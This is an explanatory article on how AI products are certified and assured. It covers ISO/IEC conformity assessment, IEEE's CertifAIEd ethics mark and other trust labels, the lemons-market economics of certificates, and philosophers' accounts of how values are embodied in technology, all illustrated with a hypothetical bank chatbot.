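# Certification and assurance of AI products, and the ethics of design behind them

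## What does it mean to certify an AI product?

An AI product is certified when an independent body assesses it and formally states that it meets requirements written in advance. Certification is one form of assurance, the wider practice of using evidence and review to give others justified confidence in a claim about a product or organisation. Schemes range from voluntary ethics marks to the assessments that European law requires before certain products go on sale. Many of the criteria come from philosophers and engineers who study how to design technology for values such as privacy and fairness. Buyers usually see the result as a mark, showing that the product passed, or as a label, which may show grades.

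The vocabulary for certifying AI products predates the technology. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define it in *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), which grew out of terms for certifying manufactured goods. Its central term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. A scheme is the set of rules that describes the things being assessed, identifies the requirements and sets out the assessment method.

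Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about fees and lost cards. A vendor offers one built on a language model it licenses from a large AI company. The vendor has added standing instructions, a search over the bank's documents, and a button that passes the customer to a human. The vendor's brochure carries a badge with the word "certified". To learn what the badge means, the bank has to find out what was assessed, by whom, against which requirements, and on what evidence.

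### The object

ISO/IEC lists products, processes, services, designs, data, claims, persons and organisations as possible objects of assessment, alone or in combination. Six objects matter for the chatbot.

| Object | In the bank's case | What a certificate for it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Past customer conversations that the vendor used to tune the chatbot | Whether the chatbot learned the right things from them |
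| Model | The licensed language model | How it behaves with the vendor's instructions and the bank's documents |
| System | The model with the software around it | Whether the bank sets it up and staffs it as the assessor assumed |
| Product in use | The chatbot on the bank's website, with real customers | Whether it would do as well at another bank |
| Organisation | The vendor's policies, roles and procedures | Whether this particular chatbot is any good |
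| Person | An engineer who has passed an examination | Whether the vendor follows that engineer's advice |

The badge could refer to any row of the table, but a hurried reader will assume it refers to the chatbot on the website. If the vendor holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, an auditor has examined how the vendor assigns responsibility and handles risk, but may never have tested the chatbot. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft of guidance for AI certification, records a dispute over how much to rely on such certificates. Some wanted to pair them with a product certificate, which they thought would give the strongest grounds for trust. Others objected that an organisation sets its own objectives for its management system and does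 its own risk assessment, so both may fall short of what outsiders would accept.

A certificate for the model misleads in a different way. The model may do very well on banking questions in a laboratory, while the vendor's search tool gives it last year's fee table, which it then repeats to customers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators mostly assess only the model and its outputs, and so miss who uses the system, for what purpose and under what oversight. The Digital Trust Council published the paper to advocate independent certification, but a certificate for the model would miss the outdated fee table whether or not one accepts that remedy.

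Even a certificate for the whole system covers only the stated use and version. If the bank later lets the chatbot discuss mortgages, which the assessor never considered, the certificate doesn't cover those conversations. ISO/IEC's drafters wanted certificates to name the intended users and uses and, where relevant, the uses to avoid. Their note on whether a patch should trigger a new assessment begins, "Not sure how to tackle this."

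Two years later the guidance has advanced, but ISO still lists it as a draft. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), the German standards institute's notice of the successor draft, gives 3 November 2026 as the end of public comment. Anyone setting up an AI certification scheme today therefore relies on general certification rules, plus whatever the scheme's owner adds.

### The requirements

A specified requirement is a need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or a technical specification. It can be detailed, such as "the chatbot gives the correct fee in 98 of 100 test questions", or general, such as "the chatbot treats customers fairly". Two assessors would probably agree on whether a chatbot meets the first requirement but could easily disagree about the second.

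The ISO/IEC draft lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, from accuracy and privacy to truthfulness and verifiability. Some early readers objected that evaluating one system for all of them would take too long. The drafters replied that scheme owners would choose which ones to cover, probably only a few at first. A chatbot certified only for accuracy could therefore still leak account details. The drafters also keep a property on the list only if someone can describe it in a measurable and assessable way. The list excludes properties that can't be described this way, however much the bank's customers care about them.

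A certificate is meant to give assurance that a product meets the requirements, but ISO/IEC notes that this assurance is not by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. If the chatbot quotes the wrong overdraft fee to ten thousand people, the bank will need to check its contract with the vendor for any such guarantee.

### The assessor, and who checks the assessor

When the vendor assesses its own chatbot, the assessment is first-party, even if the vendor hires an outside consultant who works under its control. If the bank tries out the chatbot before signing, the assessment is second-party, because the bank has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC also counts consumer organisations and consumer-protection regulators as second parties, since they represent users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

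A statement issued by a first party is called a declaration, and one issued by a third party is called a certification. There is no special term for a second party's statement. "Certified" on a brochure should therefore mean that a third party issued the statement. The CE marking, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules, often rests on the manufacturer's own assessment alone.

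Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control, so a certifier can be independent even if the companies it assesses pay it. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body, note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the EU's AI law for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one.

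Accreditation is the main safeguard against this. An accreditation body attests that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority. It judges assessors against whichever standard in the ISO/IEC 17000 series applies to their work.

| Assessor | Standard | Possible work on the chatbot |
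|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Puts a fixed set of questions to it and measures the error rate |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines it and judges whether customers can easily reach a human |
| Certifier of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Audits the vendor's procedures for developing AI |
| Certifier of products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 | Decides whether the chatbot meets the scheme's requirements |

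A certifier whose accreditation covers only ISO/IEC 17021-1 has shown competence in judging how organisations run themselves, so a bank that wants the chatbot itself assessed should look for accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065. Jacobs and colleagues report that European accreditation bodies also prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for outside assessors under the AI Act's own third-party procedure, because those assessors examine the product's technical documentation as well as audit the provider's quality management.

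The series is under revision. ISO published a new edition of the inspection standard in March 2026, and *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the British accreditation body UKAS, gives inspection bodies three years to move to it. The product-certification standard has reached its final draft, according to EVS's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), an entry in the Estonian standards catalogue.

*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes five levels of conformity assessment. The lowest is the product, such as a chatbot, and the requirements it must meet. Above it are the rules for carrying out that kind of assessment, the general standard for the assessor, the assessor's accreditation for a given activity, and ISO/IEC 17011, which sets requirements for accreditation bodies. Voluntary schemes can skip levels. ISO/IEC would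 let a scheme accept certifiers that are accredited, belong to a peer-review group, or simply declare themselves competent, and certification by the last group still counts as third-party.

### The evidence

Standard ways for assessors to gather evidence include testing, inspection and auditing. Testing determines a characteristic of the product by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might put 2,000 questions to the chatbot and count the wrong answers. Inspection leaves more room for professional judgement, as when an experienced examiner works through the chatbot and decides whether its warnings are clear enough. In an audit, the assessor collects information and compares it with requirements set in advance, for instance by pulling fifty complaints from the vendor's files and checking whether anyone acted on them.

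Assessors evaluate a vendor's claims separately, through verification or validation. Verification checks whether a claim about the past is true, such as that the vendor's chatbot resolved 70% of queries at another bank last year. The vendor might also claim that the chatbot will halve waiting times at this bank. Nobody can confirm that in advance, so an assessor can only judge whether it is plausible for the intended use, which is called validation. Software engineers use both words for stages in building a system, so a vendor that calls its model "validated" may be referring only to its own development work.

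Testing alone gives limited assurance about software, because no laboratory can try every sentence a customer might type. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, by CEN and CENELEC, describes a precedent in medical devices. Under the EU's older rules, official assessors expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system to assessment. They reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so the remaining confidence must come from how it is built and monitored. The newer rules no longer require this assessment, but CEN and CENELEC know of no maker of such devices that has chosen a route without it. A software certificate may therefore rest heavily on evidence about the producer, even though it certifies the product. The bank has to read the scheme's rules to see how much the assessors examined the chatbot itself.

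Someone at the certifier reviews the evidence, decides whether it demonstrates conformity, and if so issues the certificate. The certifier may then repeat parts of the assessment at intervals, a practice called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product stops meeting the requirements. The ISO/IEC draft suggests that the certificate include a unique identifier for the system, the requirements with their publication dates, the intended uses, the issuing body and its accreditation status, the dates of issue and expiry, and the deadline for any further assessment. A vendor's badge without the certificate gives the bank very little information.

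### Why certificates exist at all

Vendors of good and bad chatbots can all tell the bank that their product is good, so the bank can't use that claim to distinguish them. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out what happens to such a market, using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one).

Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004), give figures that carry over easily to chatbots. A good product is worth 2,000 dollars to a buyer, and its owner will not sell for less than 1,600. A bad one is worth 1,000 to a buyer and 800 to its owner. Every sale could leave both sides better off, but buyers cannot tell the two apart, so they offer the average value. If 40% of the products are bad, that is 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 1,600 dollars, just enough to keep the good sellers in. A small rise to 50% lowers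 the average to 1,500, and the good sellers leave. Buyers can work this out too, so they offer no more than 1,000 for the bad products that remain.

A credible certificate fixes this. A buyer will pay up to 2,000 dollars for a product known to be good, so its seller can afford to spend up to 400 proving it. But suppose the certificate costs 100 dollars and some bad products are certified too. Sellers of good products now need a price of 1,700, which buyers will pay only if bad products make up no more than 30% of the certified ones. Above that share, the certified market unravels as the uncertified one did. Sellers of bad products have a strong incentive to apply, since the certificate would raise their price from 1,000 to 1,700. Akerlof saw the same problem in education, where schools certify talent for employers. The schools must be credible, and pupils of unreliable ones are worse off.

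His own model has a bleaker result, in which nobody trades even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p, only owners of cars with x below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which buyers value at 0.75p. This is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody buys.

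Autor shows that the process reverses when sellers can prove quality cheaply. In his example, paintings are worth up to 100,000 dollars to their owners and 50 percent more to buyers. If appraisals are free, the owners of the best paintings get them. That lowers what buyers will pay for the rest, which leads the next owners to get appraisals too, until only the owner of a worthless painting has no reason to get one. If an appraisal costs 5,000 dollars, it pays only for paintings worth at least 10,000 to their owners, and the cheaper ones do not sell. A fixed assessment fee would similarly burden AI products, most heavily those with little money at stake.

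Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI is now such a market, and that voluntary disclosure will not fix it. A company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives material to competitors and lawyers, while a company that keeps quiet avoids this, and nobody has checked what either of them publishes. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is decent evidence that investors feel unable to judge, but it does not show that good products have left the market.

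The analogy is also imperfect. Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they sell, but a vendor that licenses its model and has never measured how often the chatbot misleads people may know little more than the bank does. In Akerlof's account, trade goes ahead when buyer and seller share the same uncertainty. An assessment would then provide knowledge that neither side had. The owner of a car also soon finds out whether it is a lemon, whereas a bank might run its chatbot for years without noticing that customers who write poor English get worse answers. Economists call products with such qualities credence goods, because the buyer has to take them on trust even after using them.

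Other arrangements can serve the same purpose as certificates. Autor mentions warranties, brand names, licensing, legal liability and mandatory disclosure, and the bank could well prefer a contract under which the vendor pays for every wrong answer. Akerlof warned that the private institutions that arise to solve the problem tend to be few and large, and can gain power that is itself harmful.

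## What do existing ethics marks and trust labels say about a product?

Suppose the badge on the vendor's brochure is an IEEE CertifAIEd mark. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, has been developing this scheme for certifying the ethics of AI systems since 2018. It markets the scheme as "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI". Following the chatbot through the scheme helps show what the mark means for the bank.

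### From enquiry to mark

IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, a leaflet for applicants, describes four phases. In the first, an enquiry, an IEEE-authorised assessor meets the vendor and they agree on the scope, timetable and budget. They would decide at this stage whether to assess the chatbot as the bank runs it or the vendor's general product.

In the second phase, ethical profiling, the assessor and the vendor agree on which human values the product affects and how strongly. The profile determines which of four sets of criteria apply: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE allows an assessment to use any subset of the four, so a chatbot could earn the mark without anyone examining it for bias. The vendor helps draw up the profile and has an interest in being assessed against fewer criteria.

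The third phase is the assessment itself. The assessor gives the vendor the criteria, and the vendor collects evidence that the chatbot meets each one. The assessor explains the requirements and comments on the evidence along the way. The vendor then writes a "Case for Ethics", a detailed argument that the product conforms.

In the last phase, an authorised certifier independently reviews the Case for Ethics, writes a report, issues the certificate and adds the product to a registry. The review's independence matters because by then the assessor has spent weeks or months helping the vendor prepare. But the certifier works mainly from the file the vendor compiled. If the vendor left out a weakness and the assessor missed it, the certifier may well miss it too.

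In the leaflet, IEEE says the mark indicates that a product supports people's "autonomy and freedoms". On its European site, it describes the scheme more modestly, as an assessment of "the ethics governance" during design and implementation. The bank needs to look at the criteria to see which description fits better.

### The transparency criteria

IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* contains the top level of one of the four sets. That level has nine goals. Six are "drivers", which promote transparency, and three are "inhibitors", which work against it. IEEE included the inhibitors because staffing, management and technical limits often frustrate good intentions.

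| Goal | Type | Example of a requirement | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational governance | Driver | A framework that ensures legal responsibility and ethical accountability | Organisation chart |
| Clarity of operations | Driver | A documented design overview, with a summary for the public | Design specifications and manuals |
| Awareness of AI interaction | Driver | Users know whether the product contains AI | Pop-up box, or terms and conditions |
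| Confidence in system behaviour | Driver | Mechanisms to detect and log deviations | Logs of inputs and outcomes |
| Accessible control and feedback | Driver | Users can see how the system uses their data and have a say in it | Map of the points where users can consent or opt out |
| Upholding ethical integrity | Driver | An ethical profile of the system that matches the organisation's policies | Register of ethical issues |
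| Behavioural obfuscation | Inhibitor | No covering up of effects on third parties | Notes and logs of those effects |
| Concern with liability | Inhibitor | Transparency comes before worries about lawsuits | Advance commitment from legal counsel |
| Protection of trade secrets | Inhibitor | No use of trade secrets as a reason to avoid transparency | Written reasons for any compromises |

The goals break down into 28 requirements, of which 26 are normative (mandatory) and two are instructive (recommended). The two recommended requirements are to simulate how the system will operate before designing it and to model its interactions in various environments. A vendor must have an organisation chart to conform, but it doesn't have to do either kind of modelling.

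Some of the mandatory requirements are hard to apply as written. One is worded "Presence of transparency-related legal cases of product", but the matching evidence is an absence of such cases, which is presumably what IEEE wants. Another requires duty holders to avoid bias and discrimination, but none of the nine items of evidence under that goal concerns bias. One of the nine, for example, is a disclosure of the operating organisation's major shareholders. A third requires logs of the system's behaviour for every input, with regular transfers to a central server. This could harm the privacy of the bank's customers, who will type account details into the chatbot, and the assessor may not have selected the privacy criteria.

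IEEE assigns the requirements to five kinds of duty holder: developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators. In the bank's case, the AI company develops the model, the vendor integrates and maintains the chatbot, the bank operates it, and a financial regulator enforces the law. Customers count as stakeholders but have no duties. Every requirement in the published table applies to all five, so the table doesn't help the bank and the vendor divide the work. For example, the vendor can build a button that transfers customers to a human, but the bank has to employ that person.

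The scheme also has three levels of impact. Low-impact systems must meet the fewest requirements, medium-impact systems must meet more, and systems likely to harm people's health, safety, security or welfare must meet them all. The vendor could argue that a chatbot for questions about fees is low-impact. The bank's compliance officer might reply that a customer who gets the wrong instructions about a stolen card could lose her savings. All 28 published requirements already apply at the low level, so any extra requirements for the higher levels are presumably in the more detailed criteria, which the published specification leaves out.

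IEEE states that its transparency specification is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". A focus group of volunteers wrote it, and it did not go through the consensus process used for IEEE's standards. The accountability criteria have a similar origin, in 16 workshops mentioned in IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability*. In Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024), the testing company TÜV SÜD, which audits products under the scheme, instead derives the criteria from IEEE 7000, a standard for building ethical concerns into system design. The transparency specification does not list IEEE 7000 among its 26 sources. The mark therefore does not prove that a product conforms to an IEEE standard.

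### Telling customers that they face an AI

The goal that fits the bank's chatbot best is awareness of AI interaction, which concerns systems that a reasonable person might mistake for a human. It has three mandatory requirements. Users must know what kind of product they are dealing with, including whether it contains AI. They must be able to opt out. And they must be able to challenge a decision by the AI "effectively and efficiently". IEEE lists five items of evidence:

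- reasonable and proportionate information to make users aware
- a specific way of giving it before use, such as a product specification, terms and conditions or a pop-up box
- a way for users to acknowledge it or consent
- a way to opt out, such as speaking to a human operator
- a way to challenge the AI's decision

For the first requirement, the vendor might submit a screenshot of a banner that reads "You are chatting with an automated assistant". The screenshot proves that the banner exists, but not that customers notice it. Terms and conditions would also count as informing users, but someone who has just lost a card is unlikely to read them. A survey asking 200 customers afterwards whether they had been talking to a person would be better evidence, but IEEE's list does not include one.

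The chatbot already has a button for reaching a human, so the vendor can document the opt-out in a page or two. But if a customer waits fifty minutes after pressing it, or presses it at night when nobody is on duty, she can't opt out in practice. An assessor could ask for waiting times, though the list doesn't require them.

The gap is widest for challenges to a decision. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that he doesn't qualify for a refund. The vendor submits a complaint form and a written procedure, which match the list because they give the customer a way to challenge the decision. To show that the process works "effectively and efficiently", the vendor would also need records, which a new product doesn't have yet, of how many customers complained, how long they waited and how often a human reversed the chatbot's answer.

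The assessor then scores the evidence from 1 to 5. A 3 means the product meets the baseline requirements and is the usual pass mark, though critical requirements may call for more. Suppose the chatbot gets 5 for telling customers, 4 for the opt-out and 1 for challenges. The plain average is 3.3, which is a pass, even though customers have no working way to contest a decision. As a safeguard, IEEE also requires the assessor to report any critical findings on mandatory requirements. But the specification neither defines a critical finding nor gives a formula for combining the scores, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's judgement.

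The specification lists 42 items of evidence across all nine goals. About six would record what the system did, such as accuracy figures, logs, and audit reports on its behaviour over time. A few more come from other people, including interviews with staff and clients. Most of the rest are documents about design, policy and responsibilities, or features that a document can describe. The specification doesn't require the assessor to ask the chatbot any questions, though an assessor may choose to.

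Documents are still useful because an organisation chart, for example, can show whether anyone at the vendor is responsible for reading complaints, which a laboratory can't learn by testing the chatbot's answers. But the criteria rely so heavily on documents that "ethics governance" describes the mark better than support for "autonomy and freedoms" does.

### The certificate in Vienna

IEEE first tried the scheme at Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna that provides energy, public transport and other services. Its energy business receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Staff used to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories, which took one person's whole working day. Wiener Stadtwerke trained a system on several hundred thousand old emails to do the sorting. A human still reads every message and decides what to do about it.

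The fullest public account of the pilot is an IEEE article by Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, so it gives the applicant's view. A panel of five IEEE experts considered 26 ethical values, including dignity and trust, and rated how likely the system was to undermine each one. They judged the overall risk to be low and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria. Because of the low risk, Wiener Stadtwerke had to address only 43 of the accountability criteria. Some were technical, such as error analysis, and others concerned the organisation, such as avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference".

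The company's Case for Ethics ran to 150 pages. *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Neppel, Schabus and colleagues, 2022), slides for a meeting on AI in Austrian public administration, gives examples of the evidence, including system architecture, strategy papers, screenshots, role definitions, meeting minutes, organisation charts and data analysis results. The data analysis results are the most likely of these to show how well the sorting worked. In reply, the panel commented on all 43 criteria, saying how far the company had met each one and what it could improve.

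The scrutiny was extensive for a system whose typical mistake is sending an email to the wrong team. But outsiders can't judge how good it was, because Schabus's article gives neither the system's error rate nor the full list of criteria. In a comment below the article, a reader who was considering the scheme asked for the whole report and the lists of values and criteria.

The public announcements were much broader than the assessment. IEEE (2021) announced that the City of Vienna had become the first city in the world to earn the mark. On its website, Wiener Stadtwerke says the certification programme is meant to ensure "transparency, privacy and more", although the panel applied only the accountability criteria. A resident who read both might think that experts had checked the city's AI for privacy. She would be justified in concluding only that, in 2021, IEEE's experts accepted Wiener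 Stadtwerke's documented case that one email-sorting system met 43 accountability criteria.

A later certificate followed an assessment of all four topics. Euro Security reports that TÜV SÜD spent about a year assessing an AI product from Digicust, an Austrian start-up that automates customs clearance. TÜV SÜD examined technical features as well as ethical ones. IEEE's certificate states that the product, DEXTER IDP version 06.2024, complied with all applicable requirements "as detailed in the assessment report issued to the submitter". A customer who wants the details therefore has to ask Digicust for the report. IEEE also disclaims any warranty or liability arising from the certification.

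If the bank's vendor holds the same kind of certificate, the bank may infer that an authorised certifier accepted the vendor's documented case that this version of the chatbot met the criteria selected for it. To learn more, the bank should ask for the assessment report and the Case for Ethics.

### Other badges with the same name

The vendor may hold a lesser credential than a product certificate. IEEE uses the CertifAIEd name for several credentials, and the bank could easily confuse them.

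| What the vendor shows | What it rests on | What the bank may infer |
|---|---|---|
| CertifAIEd product mark | A Case for Ethics and an independent certifier's review | "This version met the criteria selected for it." |
| "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo | A basic review by a licensed assessor | "An assessor has looked at this product, but it is not certified." |
| CertifAIEd professional certificate | A person's training in AI ethics | "This employee has passed IEEE's course." |

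IEEE says products with the "Assessed with" logo do not meet the requirements for certification, and describes the review as a bridge towards it. A company pays $499 a year for each listing and can later upgrade to full certification for $2,999, less the listing fee. IEEE also tells companies the logo "proves company dedication to ethical AI". A basic review of one product can't prove that, and a buyer who sees "assessed" and "CertifAIEd" together may well think the product is certified.

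The public lists need the same care, because IEEE keeps separate registries for certified products and certified professionals. A third list, of IEEE's authorised assessors, had about 300 people and no products in mid-2026. The vendor's chief engineer could be on a list of people even if no one had assessed the chatbot. The bank should look in the product registry for the chatbot's own name and version.

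### Schemes that promise less, or more

Fairly Trained, an American non-profit, certifies only how a developer obtained its training data. Ed Newton-Rex founded it after resigning from the AI company Stability AI, because he thought generative AI was exploiting creators. *Generative ai copyright violation fair training label certification*, a copy of a report by the news site The Verge hosted at thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes its first certificate, Licensed Model, for developers that license the protected material they train on. Fairly Trained refuses it to developers who rely on fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It had certified nine companies by the time it launched in January 2024.

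If the language model behind a bank's chatbot has a Fairly Trained certificate, the bank may infer that the developer showed Fairly Trained it had licensed the copyrighted material used to train the model. The certificate doesn't show whether the chatbot quotes the right fees. A developer without one hasn't necessarily broken the law, since a court might accept its fair-use defence. The licensing requirement is precise enough for assessors to agree on whether a developer meets it, because a licence either exists or doesn't.

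Other certifiers check the company's own claims. The British standards body BSI tests models and datasets for its AI Performance Mark of Trust. When the technology firm iVolution earned the mark, BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026) announced that the company's models and datasets were "performing as reported". A buyer may infer only that BSI tested the models and data and found that they performed as the company reported. BSI adds that users can therefore trust the products' safety and security. That doesn't follow, because a chatbot whose maker reports an error rate of 20% performs as reported if it gets a fifth of its answers wrong.

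UL Solutions' *AI Marketing Claim Verification* works in a similar way for individual advertising claims, such as a claim to protect data privacy, and some of its assessments lead to a grade from Silver to Diamond. A buyer can infer that UL Solutions checked that particular claim. Nemko Digital offers a much broader assurance with its *AI Trust Mark*, which it bases on a governance and compliance review: that a product complies with regulations, ethical AI practices and industry best practices. It is safer to infer only that Nemko reviewed how the product's maker handles governance and compliance, and was satisfied. A buyer who wants to rely on anything more should ask which regulations and practices Nemko checked.

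The Digital Trust Label covers digital services, with or without AI. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, launched it in 2022 with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair interaction with users. An outside auditor checks the service against them. The bank can infer that the service met the label's criteria in those four areas at the time of the audit. It should ask the vendor for the date of the last audit and confirm with the issuer that the label is still valid, because a logo can stay on a website long after an audit has lapsed.

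In all these schemes the company applies for the assessment, so the public rarely hears about the products that fail. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for families, chooses which AI products to rate and doesn't need the maker's consent, so it can publish bad results. In 2025 it concluded that AI companion apps posed unacceptable risks to anyone under 18. Its reviewers try out the product much as a family would, so they see how it behaves but have little access to the company's files. In ISO/IEC's terms, a consumer organisation like this is a second party, so its rating is not a certification. A parent may infer from the rating that Common Sense Media's reviewers tried the product and judged it to be that risky for children. The bank could learn something from such a rating if teenagers use its chatbot, but the reviewers were not looking for wrong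 overdraft fees.

One of the newest marks comes from AIQA Global, a Chicago firm that began by rating companies. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) describes the firm's AIQ Score, which runs from 0 to 200 with a mean of 100, like an IQ score. It uses 250 data points, 50 for each of five areas: strategic alignment, oversight, technical robustness, responsible AI and compliance, and education. Chase Malackowski, who developed the method and co-founded the firm, says it measures how ready a company is to adopt AI as the technology changes.

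AIQA Global moved from companies to products on 5 November 2026, when its *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026) announced a Certified Product Seal and invited buyers to check for it. The title concerns how a company runs the AI in its product, which is again a matter of governance. A cautious buyer may infer that AIQA vouches for that governance. Before the bank takes the seal as evidence about the chatbot's answers, it should ask AIQA whether anyone tested them.

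## How do values get into a product, according to philosophers of technology?

Philosophers of technology have long argued over whether a product can have values. A bank that sees an ethics mark on a chatbot will probably conclude that the chatbot respects values such as privacy and transparency, but if only people have values, the mark could describe the vendor at most. The philosophers' answers matter to an assessor, who could examine what the vendor intended, how it designed the chatbot, or what happens to customers.

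### Are artefacts neutral?

In "Guns don't kill, people kill", the philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the view that users have purposes but tools don't, so it makes no sense to praise or blame a tool. A bread knife can cut a loaf or kill somebody, and the person holding it decides which. If Pitt is right, a chatbot that pushes customers into loans reveals something about the people who built and run it, but has no bad values itself.

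The usual reply is that design makes some uses of a tool easier than others, even if the tool itself has no purposes. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning give the example of an office calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail. The calendar makes it easy to hold staff accountable and hard for them to keep their appointments private, even if no manager meant to pry. On this account, users still choose what to do with a tool, within the limits of its design. They can use a screwdriver as a poker or to dig up weeds, but it works poorly as a pillow.

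This is enough to refute strict neutrality, but the same reasoning would attribute values to products that don't seem to have them. A sharp knife also makes killing easier, yet few people would say that a bread knife has killing as one of its values. A philosopher who thinks products can have values therefore needs a way to tell which of a product's effects count toward its values.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

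Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, distinguishes intended, realised and embodied values. Intended values are the ones designers aim for, and realised values are the ones that come about in use. A product embodies a value if its designed properties have the potential to achieve or contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances, and if they have that potential because someone designed the product for that value.

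A sea dike embodies safety, because engineers designed it to stop floods and it does stop them. A bread knife doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it to kill. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, however much its designers cared about patients, because it fails to help them.

Van de Poel doesn't rely on intentions or results alone, and either can mislead. A well-meaning vendor can build a bad chatbot. A single fatal crash doesn't prove that a self-driving car is unsafe, because the driver may have misused it or the circumstances may have been very unusual. Results are also known only after release, which is too late for a buyer who has to decide now.

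| Kind of value | What to ask about the chatbot | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Did the vendor set out to protect privacy? | Policies, minutes, design documents |
| Embodied | Does the design protect privacy when the bank uses the chatbot properly? | Design documents and tests under proper use |
| Realised | Do this bank's customers keep their privacy? | Logs, complaints and surveys after release |

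Most of the documents on IEEE's transparency list are good evidence of what a vendor intended and how it designed the product, but weaker evidence that the design works.

Van de Poel's definition has trouble with unintended harm. Suppose a recommender system, built to serve its customers, steadily traps them in echo chambers. Under his definition, the system doesn't embody untruth, because nobody designed it to spread untruth. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes dropping the reference to intentions. Van de Poel answers that every possible misuse would then count, so the bread knife would embody killing. He prefers to say that once a harm recurs systematically, designers have a duty to redesign the product, and that until they do, it fails to embody the opposite, positive value.

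That account works well enough for a certifier, who only has to decide whether a product embodies fairness, but it is less satisfying for a customer who wants to say that the product is biased. A middle position counts the regular effects of ordinary use, whether or not anyone intended them. Echo chambers would then count against the recommender, but murder still wouldn't count against the knife, because it isn't a regular effect of ordinary use.

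Van de Poel lists five kinds of parts in an AI system: technical artefacts, people, the rules people follow, artificial agents, and the rules in code that govern those agents. A system embodies a value if, when everyone follows the rules, it serves that value because of parts that someone designed to serve it. The other parts needn't embody the value. For example, the language model behind a bank's chatbot might repeat an account number to a stranger, while a filter in the vendor's software and a rule for the bank's staff make the whole system protect privacy.

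Systems that learn after release can also lose values. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for extra scrutiny. To keep it free from bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the inputs, and then postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still learn a biased rule from skewed examples, from the past decisions of civil servants, or from feedback on which investigations uncovered fraud. Nobody wrote this rule, and inspecting the network may not reveal it. In van de Poel's term, the system has "disembodied" the value of freedom from bias.

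Umbrello and van de Poel would therefore extend the design process over the product's whole life, with monitoring and redesign after release. Van de Poel also suggests making some of the rules in code unalterable, so that the system can't change them as it learns. The bank's chatbot may never retrain itself, but if the vendor replaces the model or rewrites the instructions, an assessor can't assume that the chatbot still embodies the old values.

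### Value sensitive design

Van de Poel's account gives assessors a definition of what it means for a product to embody a value, but designers also need a method for building the value in. The best known is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed. It combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and revise as they go. In conceptual investigations, they work out whom the design affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, they study how people understand the values and how they behave. In technical investigations, they examine how a technology supports or hinders a value, or build one that supports it better.

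An early project concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information did so without telling visitors or asking for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users said they wanted sites to ask.

The researchers began with informed consent and drew on the ethics of medical and other research with human subjects to arrive at five criteria. The site must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them. The user must also act voluntarily, be competent to decide, and have a clear opportunity to accept or decline.

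They then applied the criteria to Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved by giving users more information about cookies and more ways to refuse them. But in 1999 both still accepted every cookie by default, and neither explained what harm a particular cookie might do.

The researchers then redesigned the Mozilla browser. A sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise, and clicking a cookie opened its controls. User trials exposed a gap in the original concept, because people who are constantly asked for consent start to accept or refuse automatically. The researchers therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. By this criterion, the pop-up box on IEEE's list is poor evidence if people dismiss it without reading it.

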